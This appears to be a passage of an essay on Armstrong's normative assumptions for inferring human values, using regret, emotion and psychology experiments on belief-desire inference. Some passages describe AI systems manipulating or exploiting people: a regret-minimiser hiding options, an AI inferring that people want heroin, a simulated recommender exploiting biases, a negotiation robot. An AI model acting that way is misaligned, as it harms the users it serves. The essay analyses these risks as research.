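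Armstrong allows only two planners. The rational planner p picks whatever R ranks highest, and the anti-rational planner −p picks whatever R ranks lowest. With the sword in her hands, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more to her than saying "unhappy". With the iPhone, it is worth β + δ more. The rational planner therefore produces her behaviour if β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, which he writes as γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. The anti-rational planner produces it if γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

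Suppose a rational woman has (β, γ, δ) = (−1, 3, 0). For her, saying "happy" is worth 2 more than saying "unhappy" after the sword and 1 less after the iPhone, so she says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. For an anti-rational woman with (−1, 0, 3), saying "happy" is worth 1 less after the sword and 2 more after the iPhone. She picks the worse sentence each time, so she says the same things as the rational woman.

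Neither condition mentions α. Since she can't choose her gift, nothing she does depends on which one she prefers, and each planner can go with either preference:

| Planner | (β, γ, δ) | Gift she prefers | What happens when she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | (−1, 3, 0) | Sword | She wants to tell the truth, and does |
| p | (−1, 3, 0) | iPhone | She wants to lie, and does |
| −p | (−1, 0, 3) | Sword | She wants to lie, but tells the truth by mistake |
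| −p | (−1, 0, 3) | iPhone | She wants to tell the truth, but lies by mistake |

If we assume that her regret is truthful, then α ≥ 0, which eliminates both rows in which she prefers the iPhone. Armstrong describes the result as her valuing the sword more, though his condition also allows indifference. But as he points out, she could still be anti-rational. In that case, she wants the sword and wants to lie about wanting it, but fails to lie successfully.

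The assumption does not rule out this woman because it only concerns her preference between the gifts. Reversing her planner and her entire reward function would make α negative, which the assumption forbids, but reversing her planner and only the reward terms for speech leaves α unchanged. Speaking is the only thing she does, so we have no other behaviour from which to judge whether her planner works.

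Someone choosing the next present for her can ignore the problem, because a sword is the right choice on both remaining accounts. The problem would matter more to an assistant that drafts her thank-you letters, because on the anti-rational account the assistant would serve her best by writing that she was unhappy with the sword.

### Giving her a choice

Armstrong fixes this by letting the woman act to change her chance of getting the sword. If she later says that she wanted it, he concludes that she is rational if she tried to get it and anti-rational if she tried to avoid it. The assumption about regret already establishes what she wants, so her actions show how well she pursues it.

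But she now makes two decisions, and a planner may handle one well and the other badly. If she tries to get the sword, that rules out a planner that is anti-rational in everything, but not one that is good at obtaining gifts and hopeless at lying. Armstrong appeals to simplicity here, since a mixed planner needs a longer description that specifies which decisions she handles well. If, in many variants of the experiment, she pursues the things she later says she is glad to have, the best explanation is that she is rational.

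It is easier to separate the candidates by simplicity here than in the original theorem, where the sensible pair and its mirror image differed by two minus signs. But repeating the experiment doesn't help rule out every mixed planner. A planner that is good at getting things but bad at speaking needs one exception to the general rule, whether she receives one gift or a thousand, so its disadvantage never grows. Repetition does help against a planner whose competence changes from one variant to the next, because each new variant requires another exception.

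Regret can also be about a choice rather than its outcome. Armstrong later mentions remarks such as "Why didn't I stop to think?", which lead people to see themselves as partly irrational. If the woman says this after ticking the wrong box on an order form, she is commenting directly on her planner. But such remarks can also be mistaken, since she might blame herself even after choosing well, as when she takes a 90% chance of a sword and gets the iPhone.

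Armstrong's example leaves out the degenerate planners, and including the indifferent one creates a problem. The regret assumption rules out pairing it with a reward of zero, but we can still pair it with a reward function that contains only the preferences she has expressed through regret. A short program can build this function from her policy, which includes everything she says. By the same argument as for the other degenerate pairs, this pair is therefore close to the minimum complexity, and it fully satisfies the regret assumption. Its reward function is right about the sword, but it assigns no value to anything she has never had reason to express regret about, such as her eyesight.

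### Regret-minimisers and people who regret everything

Armstrong warns that we need to balance regret with other normative assumptions, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". He doesn't elaborate, but if a machine's account of the woman's values consists only of her regrets, the machine can satisfy her either by getting her a sword or by making sure she never regrets the iPhone. It could prevent that regret by hiding from her that a sword was available or by persuading her to expect nothing, and either may be easier than finding a sword.

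The regret assumption treats regret as evidence of which gift she prefers, so it doesn't justify any of this. Hiding the sword doesn't help someone who prefers swords. The problem arises when an observer makes the absence of regret the goal. To avoid this, the observer must also assume that she values things other than those she expresses regret about, and the observer can't derive this second assumption from her regret.

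One commenter on *Normative assumptions* raises the opposite difficulty, a "hyperregret disorder" that makes a person regret every choice. If a woman with this disorder says "unhappy" after both gifts, the assumption yields α ≤ 0 from the sword and α ≥ 0 from the iPhone, so together they imply that α = 0 and she doesn't care which gift she gets. That could easily be false, since a person may find fault with every present and still much prefer swords. In the earlier logistic model, equal rates of regret after both outcomes make κD zero, so either she is indifferent (D = 0) or her regret doesn't respond to her preferences (κ = 0).

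The commenter concludes that her regret is uninformative. This is right if we record only whether she is happy or unhappy. But if she grumbles about the sword and weeps over the iPhone, recording how strongly she regrets each gift may still reveal what she prefers.

### Regret depends on who is listening

Armstrong's own objection applies to people with no disorder. Asked whether the regret assumption is good, he answers "kinda". The woman may be speaking privately, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed her the present. She may also be talking about a different gift. How far we should believe her depends on the context in a complicated way, and Armstrong admits that his repair can therefore no longer rely on simplicity.

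Suppose she tells her aunt she is happy with the iPhone and tells her friends she is unhappy with it. Perhaps she wanted a sword and is being polite to her aunt. Or perhaps she likes the iPhone but wants her friends to think she is above such things. The first account needs the rule "her regret is truthful among friends", and the second needs "her regret is truthful among family". These rules are about equally long as programs, so their length gives little reason to prefer either account. Most of us would still bet on the first, because we already know how people tend to talk to their relatives.

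When her regret was assumed to be always truthful, any account in which she lied to somebody needed an exception, which made it less simple and counted against it. If her regret is only sometimes truthful, every account needs exceptions. Armstrong says that without a detailed description of when to believe her, we again can't tell complicated noise and biases from actual values.

He thinks a weaker assumption, that stated regret is often correct, still helps. How much it helps depends, as before, on whether the errors are independent. If each of her statements about the same two kinds of gift has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of 25 statements will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if she opens every present in front of the person who gave it, the same politeness may distort all 25 statements, and collecting more won't help.

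### Asking which regrets are genuine

Armstrong proposes asking people "meta-questions" to get a more detailed description. We could ask the woman, or somebody else, whether the regret she expressed in one situation was likely to be genuine, and then ask about other situations. If we assume the answers are correct, we get a more complicated rule for interpreting regret, and fewer planner–reward pairs fit it. He also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

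The answers to meta-questions are themselves speech acts. A woman who wants to lie about her gift may also want to lie about whether she lied. Asking her whether that second answer was honest would raise the same doubt again. Asking other people doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Armstrong himself makes this point about training a machine on statements that people have labelled as true or misleading. The labels are also human statements, so we would be using some people's biases to assess the biases of others.

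The regress ends wherever we decide to trust an answer, and some places to stop are better than others. Suppose we ask a stranger whether nieces usually mean it when they thank their aunts for a present. The stranger's answer is easier to trust than the niece's because the stranger has no reason to please the aunt, though trusting either one is a normative assumption. Asking a stranger doesn't protect us against conventions that everyone shares, such as the belief that a decent father regrets missing the school play.

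Armstrong makes another proposal in *Using lying to detect human values*, a post from March 2018. People who claim values they plainly lack often give themselves away by grimacing or hesitating. He suggests training an AI system to detect lies about facts, then applying it to many statements about values. This calibrates the system on factual statements, where human labels are easiest to verify. The method relies on the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

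Armstrong supports that assumption with an evolutionary explanation. He argues that people have a model of their own values, which evolution reused for interpreting other people. Our values therefore feel like facts to us, and lying about them sets off the same responses as lying about facts. This is plausible, but he gives no experimental evidence for it, and a commenter describes a case in which the method fails even if the explanation is true. Many people who claim to be kind or to love animals sincerely believe it and overlook their own behaviour to the contrary. Because they aren't lying, even a perfect lie detector would accept their claims.

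### Emotion as a sign of what matters

Armstrong's second proposal, from November 2017, uses emotion to help show whether some feature of a situation bears on a person's values at all. In the sword example, by contrast, an emotional reaction shows which of two outcomes a person prefers.

Armstrong starts from what people mean by irrationality. Part of it is breaking the rules of logic, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But people don't think it inconsistent to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day is a good enough reason to switch. We call a change of behaviour irrational when it happens for a reason that shouldn't matter. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter.

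Armstrong's test case is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, as in Ariely's experiment with social security numbers. He has never met anyone who argues that people really value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard. He changes the experiment so that the vendor either insults or compliments the buyer, and bets that people will pay more after a compliment. In a further version, the buyers also learn that the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world.

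In each case an extra detail changes the price people will pay. Yet Armstrong calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, and he puts the private insult somewhere in between. He explains the difference by the emotions involved. The original experiment takes place in a calm, formal room, where the buyer has little at stake except the product. An insult provokes strong feelings, and broadcasting it also exposes the buyer to other people's judgement.

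He also appeals to "narratives", the stories that people tell about themselves and others. These stories tend to contain a few complex emotions, such as shame or joy, that cover many situations. A small preference that doesn't fit the story counts as a quirk or a compulsion, something a person could lose without becoming someone else. For example, a liking for prices near 73 would be a quirk, while a dislike of being insulted fits almost anyone's story.

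### Does it separate preference from bias?

When a detail x changes the price, we want to know whether x belongs to the reward function or only affects the planner. Armstrong's assumption assigns x to the reward function if it engages emotions that figure in our narratives, and otherwise to the planner. This gives the right answers for the random number and the public insult. But those cases differ in more than emotion. A buyer who is insulted on a worldwide broadcast and still pays full price may find that other vendors treat him the same way. Even a buyer who felt nothing would have a reason to pay less, so Armstrong's judgement about this case may come from the consequences.

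We can test the role of emotion with cases that separate it from other factors. Suppose a bus driver insults a woman on her way to the shop, and she is still so angry when she arrives that she offers less for the chocolate, without noticing why. Her anger is strong and fits easily into her story about herself. But the driver has nothing to do with the chocolate, and most people would call her lower offer a mistake. Armstrong gives a similar case in later work, comparing fear of fire with fear of flying. Most people are content to be afraid of touching a flame, while many who fear flying wish they didn't. Both fears are emotional, so something else must distinguish the one that people endorse.

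People can also have preferences with hardly any emotion. A man who buys the chocolate with nuts because he likes nuts may be as calm as a participant in an anchoring experiment. Armstrong allows for this by making an exception for the buyer's preference for the product itself. But then we need to know which details are part of the product, which is close to the question Armstrong meant to use emotion to answer.

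Calm also doesn't prove that a detail is irrelevant. One reader replied to Armstrong that somebody could enjoy being anchored and willingly pay extra for it, as others pay for a film. We don't think ordinary shoppers are like this, because we have views about what people care about, and the price they pay can't establish those views.

So emotional involvement is some evidence that a detail matters to a person, but it doesn't separate preference from bias. It also doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes the detail. Even if we know that insults matter to the woman, we still have to assume that she dislikes them.

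Armstrong would first choose the emotions and narratives that we care about and train an AI system to recognise them. He would then let it study a mass of human statements, ask its own questions, and decide for itself which statements to believe. He anticipates the complaint that this is relying on human labels again, since the system has to learn to recognise shame from examples that people have labelled as shame. He replies "of course it is", because everything that people train such a system on comes down to human answers of some sort. He suspects that labels are more useful in some places than in others, and that a system which starts with our emotional categories is less likely to go badly wrong than one that invents its own.

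The defence is partly reasonable, since people probably find it easier to agree that a woman is angry than to agree on what she values. But the label "angry" is useful only if we connect it to her values. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you. You conclude that the person is likely to be angry at you and that this is not a positive thing. They call this a normative assumption, so obvious that programmers may build it into a system without noticing. Its two parts need different support. Other observations could help establish whether the person is angry, but connecting that emotion to value requires the further assumption that anger is a bad sign. Gorman and Armstrong consider a full list of such assumptions prohibitively complex to write by hand.

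### Definition or evidence

The regret assumption can't be deduced from observation, so we need another way to decide whether it is correct. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than a way to discover an existing true one. We should therefore ask whether we think the definition they give is a good one.

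A commenter objects that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and adds that a realist could accept the rest of the post. Anti-realism is common in the rationalist community, the online circle in which Armstrong was writing. But *Realism and Rationality*, an essay by someone uncomfortable with the position, presents it as in tension with some of the community's core interests. The gift example doesn't depend on that debate, because a person can doubt that there are moral facts and still believe that the woman really wants the sword.

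Armstrong argues for the definitional view on the grounds that the assumptions can't be deduced from observations, but that isn't enough to establish it. We can't deduce from observations that the future will resemble the past either, yet that assumption isn't part of the definition of tomorrow's weather, which will be the same whatever we assume. For the argument to work, there must be nothing about the woman that could make the regret assumption true or false. Armstrong believes this, but his theorem doesn't prove it.

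Armstrong's account of how to use the assumptions fits the realist's view at least as well. He describes a normative assumption as an extra update to the probabilities of two pairs that predict the same behaviour, or equivalently as a change to their prior probabilities. If two accounts of the woman start at 50% each and the regret assumption favours one by nine to one, they end at 90% and 10%. A realist can read the 10% as the chance that the favoured account is wrong. If the assumption defines her preferences, it is unclear what the 10% is a chance of. Armstrong could answer that it measures our uncertainty about which definition we would accept after more thought, but then what we would accept is a fact to be uncertain about.

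The two views also handle misleading emotions differently. In the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commenter imagines an AI system that decides that humans want heroin and avoid it by mistake. After trying it, a person would be happy and behave like someone who wants heroin. Under the sword example's rule, a person who says "I'm happy with my gift" after an injection has revealed a preference for heroin. Armstrong can reject this because it makes a bad definition of what people value. A realist can reject it because the drug produces happiness whether or not the person valued it beforehand, so the happiness is poor evidence.

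Both the realist and Armstrong need a judgement that doesn't come from the reaction. The realist's reason is more useful for new cases because it identifies a cause that an observer can look for elsewhere. Armstrong could build "ignore reactions that a drug produces" into his definition, but he would need a reason for choosing that clause, and the obvious one is that such reactions mislead us about what the person wants.

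### What Armstrong kept and what he dropped

Armstrong did not develop the regret assumption into a method. When a reader asked about the inequalities in the sword example, he explained them and added that the post was old and "mainly superseded by new ones".

Armstrong used the anchoring example for longer, but with less emotion in it. In *Three anchorings*, he compares the effects on a buyer of a number taken from their social security number, a rude vendor, and chocolate that tastes delicious rather than disgusting. He expects nearly everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, and he calls the rude vendor debatable. The broadcast no longer appears, and the clearest preference is now one that needs no strong feeling. He proposes to tell the cases apart by people's internal models of themselves and others. Two people who behave identically could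 then have different preferences because their brains process the situation differently.

He later made the idea more precise with an imaginary agent that has two parts, a modeller and an assessor. The agent watches a film scene and then offers a price for a bar of chocolate. In one scene, a wheel lands on £0.01 or £100. In another, someone bites into the bar and reveals whether it contains nuts. The agent offers £1 after the low number or the plain bar, and £3 after the high number or the nuts, so its behaviour follows the same pattern in both scenes. However, the modeller passes information about the nuts to the assessor but not the wheel's number, which affects the assessor by another route. Armstrong assumes that a variable the modeller doesn't pass on is irrelevant to the agent's reward function. On that assumption, the wheel's effect on the price is a bias and the nuts' effect is a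 preference. An agent with the opposite wiring would behave in the same way, but the wheel's effect would be its preference.

This rule gives a better answer about the bus driver. If the woman's picture of the purchase doesn't include him, his effect on her offer is a bias, however angry she is. If she thinks "I won't give this vendor my money", the vendor's rudeness is part of her picture and may be part of what she values. But to apply the rule, we must know which part of a brain is the modeller and what its signals mean, and Armstrong stipulates both.

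His later research agenda still centres on mental models. It defines a person's preferences as comparisons the person makes internally, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", and gathers them by asking short hypothetical questions. Armstrong still presents this definition as a choice that "the universe does not compel us" to make. What people say about their preferences serves as a proxy for these comparisons when they are likely to be telling the truth. A statement of regret could also be a proxy, but it no longer has the special status it had in the sword example. By the time of his 2022 interview in episode *18* of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which a system learned it.

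Gorman and Armstrong give another reason to care about how a system learns to separate values from biases. A system that knows people's biases can exploit them. They simulate a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Users respond both to what they enjoy and to tricks such as cliff-hangers. A recommender that knows everything about a user succeeds about 77% of the time but leaves the user worse off. The user's average reward is about −2.4, where zero is the value of doing something else. A recommender that always picks the video the user would prefer succeeds only 46% of the time, but gives the user a reward of about +3.

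They conclude that an AI system should learn values directly, rather than first learning the biases and then working out the values from behaviour. Truthful regret would suit this advice, because it shows that the woman wants the sword before anyone has a theory of how she makes mistakes. Yet in the simulation, the recommender that starts with only the user's preferences soon learns the user's weaknesses from what they watch, and their reward falls towards the same −2.4. Learning the values first delays the exploitation, but only the recommender that aims at what the user prefers avoids it.

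## How people infer beliefs and desires from other people's emotions

Armstrong wanted an AI system to start from the emotional categories that people already use. Psychologists have studied how people use these categories, and some of their experiments are precise enough to show what reaction model an ordinary observer uses.

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, begin with a gap in research on how people understand other minds. If we see a woman reach for a box and know that she wants a ball, we can infer that she thinks the ball is in the box. If we know instead that she thinks the ball is there, we can infer that she wants it. But we usually know neither a stranger's beliefs nor her desires, and a single action isn't enough to infer both. Wu and colleagues propose that people also use her facial expression, because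 how someone feels about an event depends on what they wanted and what they expected.

### Grace and the plane crash

Their participants, recruited online, read about a woman called Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on the plane that crashed or on a safe one. Then she finds out what happened to him. The two desires, two beliefs and two outcomes make eight cases. For each case, the researchers created Grace's face by blending photographs of standard expressions. She looks pleased if she got what she wanted and upset if she didn't, with some surprise added if she was wrong about the plane.

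In the first experiment, 52 people saw the outcome and Grace's face, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was. They correctly inferred her desire in all eight cases but singled out the right belief in only two. The surprise in her face didn't help them. Another 45 people rated how well each face suited each state of mind, and they largely ignored the surprise too. *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, suggests that surprise may simply make a happy face look happier, and that it is fleeting and easy to hide.

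In the second experiment, another 57 people also saw Grace's expression before she learned John's fate, when she could only react to what she expected. They gave the right combination the highest rating in all eight cases. Her earlier expression shows whether she expected to get what she wanted, and her later one shows whether she did, so a change between them means her expectation was wrong.

Two further experiments made Grace responsible for the outcome. On a visit to a chemical factory, she finds an unlabelled white powder and puts some in John's coffee, believing either that it is sugar or that it is poison. Participants could still tell what she wanted, but they judged her belief mostly by her action. If she looked pleased when John died, they concluded that she had thought the powder was poison, even when the researchers had designed her expression for a Grace who wanted him dead but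 thought she was giving him sugar. Participants were less certain of this when they saw her look unhappy while she waited for the result, but they still couldn't reliably identify such unlikely beliefs.

### The rule that links faces to desires

Wu and colleagues describe these inferences with Bayes' rule. Let B be Grace's belief, D her desire, A her action and O the outcome. R₀ is her reaction to the outcome she expects, and R₁ is her reaction to the actual one. Then

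In a Bayesian model, an observer infers a person's beliefs (B) and desires (D) from their action (A), its outcome (O), and their emotional reactions before (R₀) and after (R₁) they see the outcome. The probability of a particular combination of beliefs and desires is proportional to how likely it was before the observations, multiplied by how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to take that action and show each reaction: P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D).

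The last term is how plausible each combination of B and D was before anyone saw Grace act. P(A | B, D) serves as the planner, and participants assumed that she acts sensibly on what she believes. The two terms for R₀ and R₁ are the reaction model, which includes the assumption that people look pleased when they get what they want. Both terms stay fixed while the observer infers B and D.

The researchers took these probabilities from their participants. Some people rated the plausibility of each combination, others rated how likely each face was for a given belief, desire and outcome, and the model multiplied the results. In each of the four main experiments, the model's answers correlated at about 0.95 or higher with the average answers of the people who made the inferences. The correlation fell to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the photographs in the factory story with film clips of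 an actor.

This is good evidence that people use the same rule to predict facial expressions from desires and to infer desires from facial expressions. It can't show whether the rule is true, because Grace is fictional and both sides of the comparison are observers' judgments.

An example with invented figures shows what the fixed terms do. Grace hears about the crash and looks upset. She then learns that John has died, and looks pleased. Suppose that she looks pleased at an outcome with probability 0.8 if she wanted it and 0.1 if she didn't. While she waits, she looks upset with probability 0.7 if she expects something she doesn't want and 0.2 if she expects something she does. If all four combinations start out equally likely, the result is:

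| Grace wants John to | She believes his plane | Upset at first | Pleased at his death | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Crashed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Die | Was safe | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Live | Crashed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 9% |
| Live | Was safe | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |

The second face alone would make it 89% likely that she wanted him dead and 50% likely that she thought he was safe. Adding the first face raises the probability that she thought he was safe to 72%, but doesn't change the 89%.

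If we reverse the reaction model by swapping 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.7 with 0.2, Grace tends to look upset about things she wants and pleased about things she doesn't. It is now 89% likely that she wanted John to live. But the probability that she thought he was safe is still 72%, because a change of expression is a sign of a wrong expectation under either model. To infer her belief, we need only the weaker assumption that the same rule governs both expressions.

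Suppose the man who left home at 8:05 for the 8:15 train looks content as he walks to the station and dismayed when he finds the train gone. The change suggests that he expected to catch it. This counts against the account in which he wanted to miss the train and timed his departure well, because he would then have expected to miss it. The ordinary account, in which he misjudged the walk, and the fully reversed account both remain. We can rule out the reversed account only by making an assumption about the direction of his feelings.

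### How children come to use the rule

Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about one another which they did not learn from observation. Studies of children show roughly when these assumptions appear. According to research that Wu and colleagues review, ten-month-old babies look longer when someone reacts badly to reaching a goal than when the person reacts well, as if the bad reaction were unexpected. At 18 months, but not at 14 months, children use a person's reaction to work out that she likes a food they dislike.

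Children take years longer to learn to infer beliefs from emotions than to infer desires. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative, the children inferred her desire but didn't consistently infer her belief. When her expression changed, only the older children inferred both. Adults inferred both in every condition.

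Children also use some rules that adults would reject. In Wu, Baker and colleagues (2015), *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, children with an average age of nearly six could use changes in expression but did not treat surprise as a sign of a false belief. They tended to think that a character who was happy with the outcome had been right about it, and that an unhappy one had been wrong. Yet even infants seem to treat an adult's surprise as information about an event. *Expecting the Unexpected* reports that infants between 12 and 18 months usually look longer at an improbable event than at a probable one, but that an adult's surprised expression reduces or reverses the difference.

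The slow development doesn't show whether children learn the rule or whether it matures with age. A child could learn it by noticing that she feels good when she gets what she wants, then extending this to other people. That would be a form of calibration, with her own wishes as the known reward, but she would still be assuming that other people are like her.

### Disappointment and high expectations

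Grace's story has only two outcomes, and she wants one of them. Most outcomes are better or worse by degrees. In those cases, expectations create an ambiguity that the earlier assumption about regret left out.

Suppose that a diner tastes her soup and looks disappointed. Let v be the soup's value to her on a scale from 0 to 10, and m the value she expected. If her expression follows the difference,

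r = v − m,

then a face at r = −3 fits v = 2 and m = 5, a poor soup in an ordinary café. It also fits v = 7 and m = 10, an excellent soup in a restaurant that a friend had praised too highly. If she could have had a sandwich worth 4, the soup was a bad choice in the café and a good one in the restaurant. Her face is the same in both places, and we know the direction of the reaction model, but we still can't tell whether to order the soup for her again.

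Looking at her face before the first spoonful could help, as it did with Grace. If she looks mildly hopeful, m is probably nearer 5, and if she looks thrilled, it is probably nearer 10. But we would have to judge how hopeful she is, and people differ in how strongly they express their emotions. We could instead compare her reactions to two outcomes when her expectation was the same. If a waiter brings one of two soups at random and she doesn't know which is coming, m is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one reaction from the other. The coin that decided some of the man's Sundays with his mother also kept his expectation the same for both outcomes.

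Without such a comparison, reactions are least informative about the things a person can rely on. A regular customer who expects a soup worth 7 and gets one has r = 0. Her face shows no reaction, although she would care if the restaurant stopped serving the soup.

Regret should be less vulnerable to this problem than disappointment, because it depends on how the outcome compares with what another choice would have brought. In the restaurant, the diner has reason to be disappointed but no reason to regret her order, since the sandwich would have been worse. In the café, she has reason to feel both. An observer who could tell the two feelings apart would therefore know which soup to order again. To do so, the observer would need a more detailed reaction model, with separate rules for each emotion.

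### Predicting feelings on a game show

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a model of this kind about the British television programme *Golden Balls*, in which two players decide what happens to a pot of money. Each secretly chooses to split or steal it. They share the pot if both split, and neither gets anything if both steal. If only one steals, that player takes everything. Before choosing, the players talk in front of an audience and usually promise to split.

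The model begins with a player's choice and infers his preferences from it. Leaving out his concern for his reputation, the value of an outcome to him is

U = w₁ν(money − expected money) − w₂ν(lead) − w₃ν(deficit).

The lead is how much more he wins than his opponent, and the deficit is how much less. The weights measure how much he cares about money, about not taking more than his share, and about not getting less than the other player. The function ν compresses large sums, so the difference between $1,000 and $2,000 counts for more than the difference between $101,000 and $102,000. As with the soup, the value also depends on what he expected. If a player expected $30,000 and wins $10,000, the $10,000 has a negative value, as if he had lost money.

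The player weighs these values by how likely he thinks his opponent is to split, and he tends to choose the better option. In the full model, he also wants to look fair or tough to the audience. Running the model backwards from his choice gives his probable weights and expectations. People who saw only a player's choice made similar inferences. They thought a player who split cared less about money and more about fairness than one who stole.

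In the second step, the model uses his preferences to compute four evaluations of the result, which psychologists call appraisals: how good it was for him, how it differed from what he expected, how it would have differed if his opponent had chosen differently, and how it would have differed if he had chosen differently himself. In the third step, the model turns the appraisals into intensities for 20 emotions, using weights it learned from the predictions of 554 observers.

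Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on the predictions of another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph and a short description of each player. They measured the match with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.85. When they stopped it from inferring anything about a player from his choice, the score fell to 0.76. When they restricted it to money, the score fell to 0.66, and the model could hardly predict guilt, envy or gratitude. Even predictions of joy didn't depend only on money, since people expected a player who had shared the pot to be about as happy as one who had taken it all.

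When the opponent steals, people expect more regret from a player who also stole than from one who split. But the player who stole would have won nothing by splitting either. Stealing never earns less than splitting in this game, so a player who steals always has zero regret in the technical sense, measured in money. An observer who expects him to feel regret must think he cares about something else, such as having broken his promise on television.

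The model infers a player's preferences by assuming that he chooses fairly well, and it predicts his emotions by assuming that they reflect those preferences. Under these two normative assumptions, it can represent a player who steals by mistake and is sorry only as an unlikely accident. More importantly, the model learned its third step from what observers expected players to feel. Houlihan and colleagues say that they are modelling people's theory of emotion and did not test whether it is accurate. A score of 1 would mean that the model described the observers perfectly, even if the players felt something else.

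### Inferring a partner's social preferences

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review by Ong, Zaki and Goodman, uses the term "reverse appraisal" for reasoning from an emotion back to the beliefs and desires behind it. Such reasoning matters in bargaining, where each side wants to know how much the other cares about a fair result.

Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, apply the idea to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They describe a player's social preferences by an angle θ, which gives an outcome the value

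U = cos θ × (own payoff) + sin θ × (partner's payoff).

At 0° the player cares only about himself, and at 45° he cares about both players equally. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, while exploiting a cooperative partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. A selfish player would rather exploit, because he gets 5 points instead of 3, while a prosocial player would rather cooperate, because the two players get 6 points in total instead of 5. In the model, each is likely to show joy after the outcome he prefers and regret after the other. A player who looks sorry after exploiting his partner therefore seems more prosocial than one who smiles.

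They compared the model with data from 711 people who had played 20 rounds against a computer-controlled partner. The angle it inferred correlated at 0.36 with the reputation people gave the partner at the end, and its forecast of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with theirs. These correlations are much lower than those of Wu and colleagues, but the tests differ. Terada and colleagues predicted individual judgements rather than averages, and they derived the links between preferences and emotions from theory instead of asking people about them. They acknowledge that they did not check those links against self-reports or bodily measurements.

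The partner in this experiment followed one script for its moves and another for its facial expressions. Because it had no social preferences, the participants' inferences about what it valued could not be checked for accuracy. When the scripts combined an exploitative strategy with joy at cooperation and regret at exploitation, the model's estimate of the partner was more prosocial. A human negotiator can take advantage of the same rule by looking sorry after every hard bargain.

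The rule is easier to check with an artificial negotiator whose expressions follow from preferences that its programmers gave it. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study by Sato, Terada and Gratch in which people used an AI system's reactions to work out its hidden preferences, and reached agreements that served both sides better. This shows that people can interpret a system built on the rule they themselves use, but it doesn't show that human expressions follow that rule.

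Keskin and colleagues also cite the model by Terada and colleagues as a way to infer social preferences from reactions to offers, although the reactions in that experiment came after the results of each round. Their own robot reacts to people's faces while bargaining. It estimates how positive and how aroused a person looks, and adjusts what it demands. It holds its position if the signs are good and leans towards a concession if they are bad. In a study with 66 people, a version that adapted to each person's face got better results for itself than one that didn't, and people conceded more to it. The participants' own results did not change significantly.

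The robot could have achieved this success without learning what anyone valued. Detecting when people were tired and likely to give in would help it just as much, and Keskin and colleagues warn that such a system could be used this way. They also caution that a frown may mean concentration rather than anger, and that a smile may signal agreement in one culture and deception in another.

### What agreement among observers proves

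The experiments with Grace support Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share such assumptions. Separate groups of strangers, given no instructions about what a smile means, all assumed that her smile meant she had got what she wanted.

Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, give reason to doubt that a rule is probably true just because so many people agree on it. They cut 88 silent five-second clips from *Golden Balls*, each showing one player as the choices were revealed, and asked 93 people to guess what both players had done. There were four possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On average people were right 36.6% of the time, and nobody exceeded 53%.

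When both players had split, people judged 54% of the clips correctly. When both had stolen, they judged only 16% correctly, which is worse than guessing. They usually thought these players had just shared the money, when both were going home with nothing. On these clips, people were wrong more often when they felt most confident.

Two other groups rated the players' emotions, one by predicting them from a description of the game and the other by judging them from the clips. In both groups, a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of everyone else's. Houlihan and colleagues then built a model that picks the outcome whose predicted emotions best match the emotions people saw in the clip. Its choices closely matched the observers' guesses about the outcome, including their mistakes, with a concordance of 0.87. A rival model, based on the assumption that people know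 what faces each outcome really produces, reached only 0.65. So the observers seem to have agreed partly because they shared a mistaken theory of how players look when they lose.

They may still have read the players' feelings correctly. Two people who have both just been caught stealing may laugh, and an observer may be right to see amusement and wrong only about its cause. Or the players may have smiled to hide their disappointment from the cameras. In either case, someone who knew the outcome, saw the smile and applied the rule from Grace's story would wrongly conclude that the player had wanted to go home with nothing.

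The three-channel calculation would be wrong in the same way if its channels were three of these observers, because their errors have a common cause. Houlihan and colleagues could discover the errors because the programme had recorded what each player chose, but no such record exists of what the players valued.

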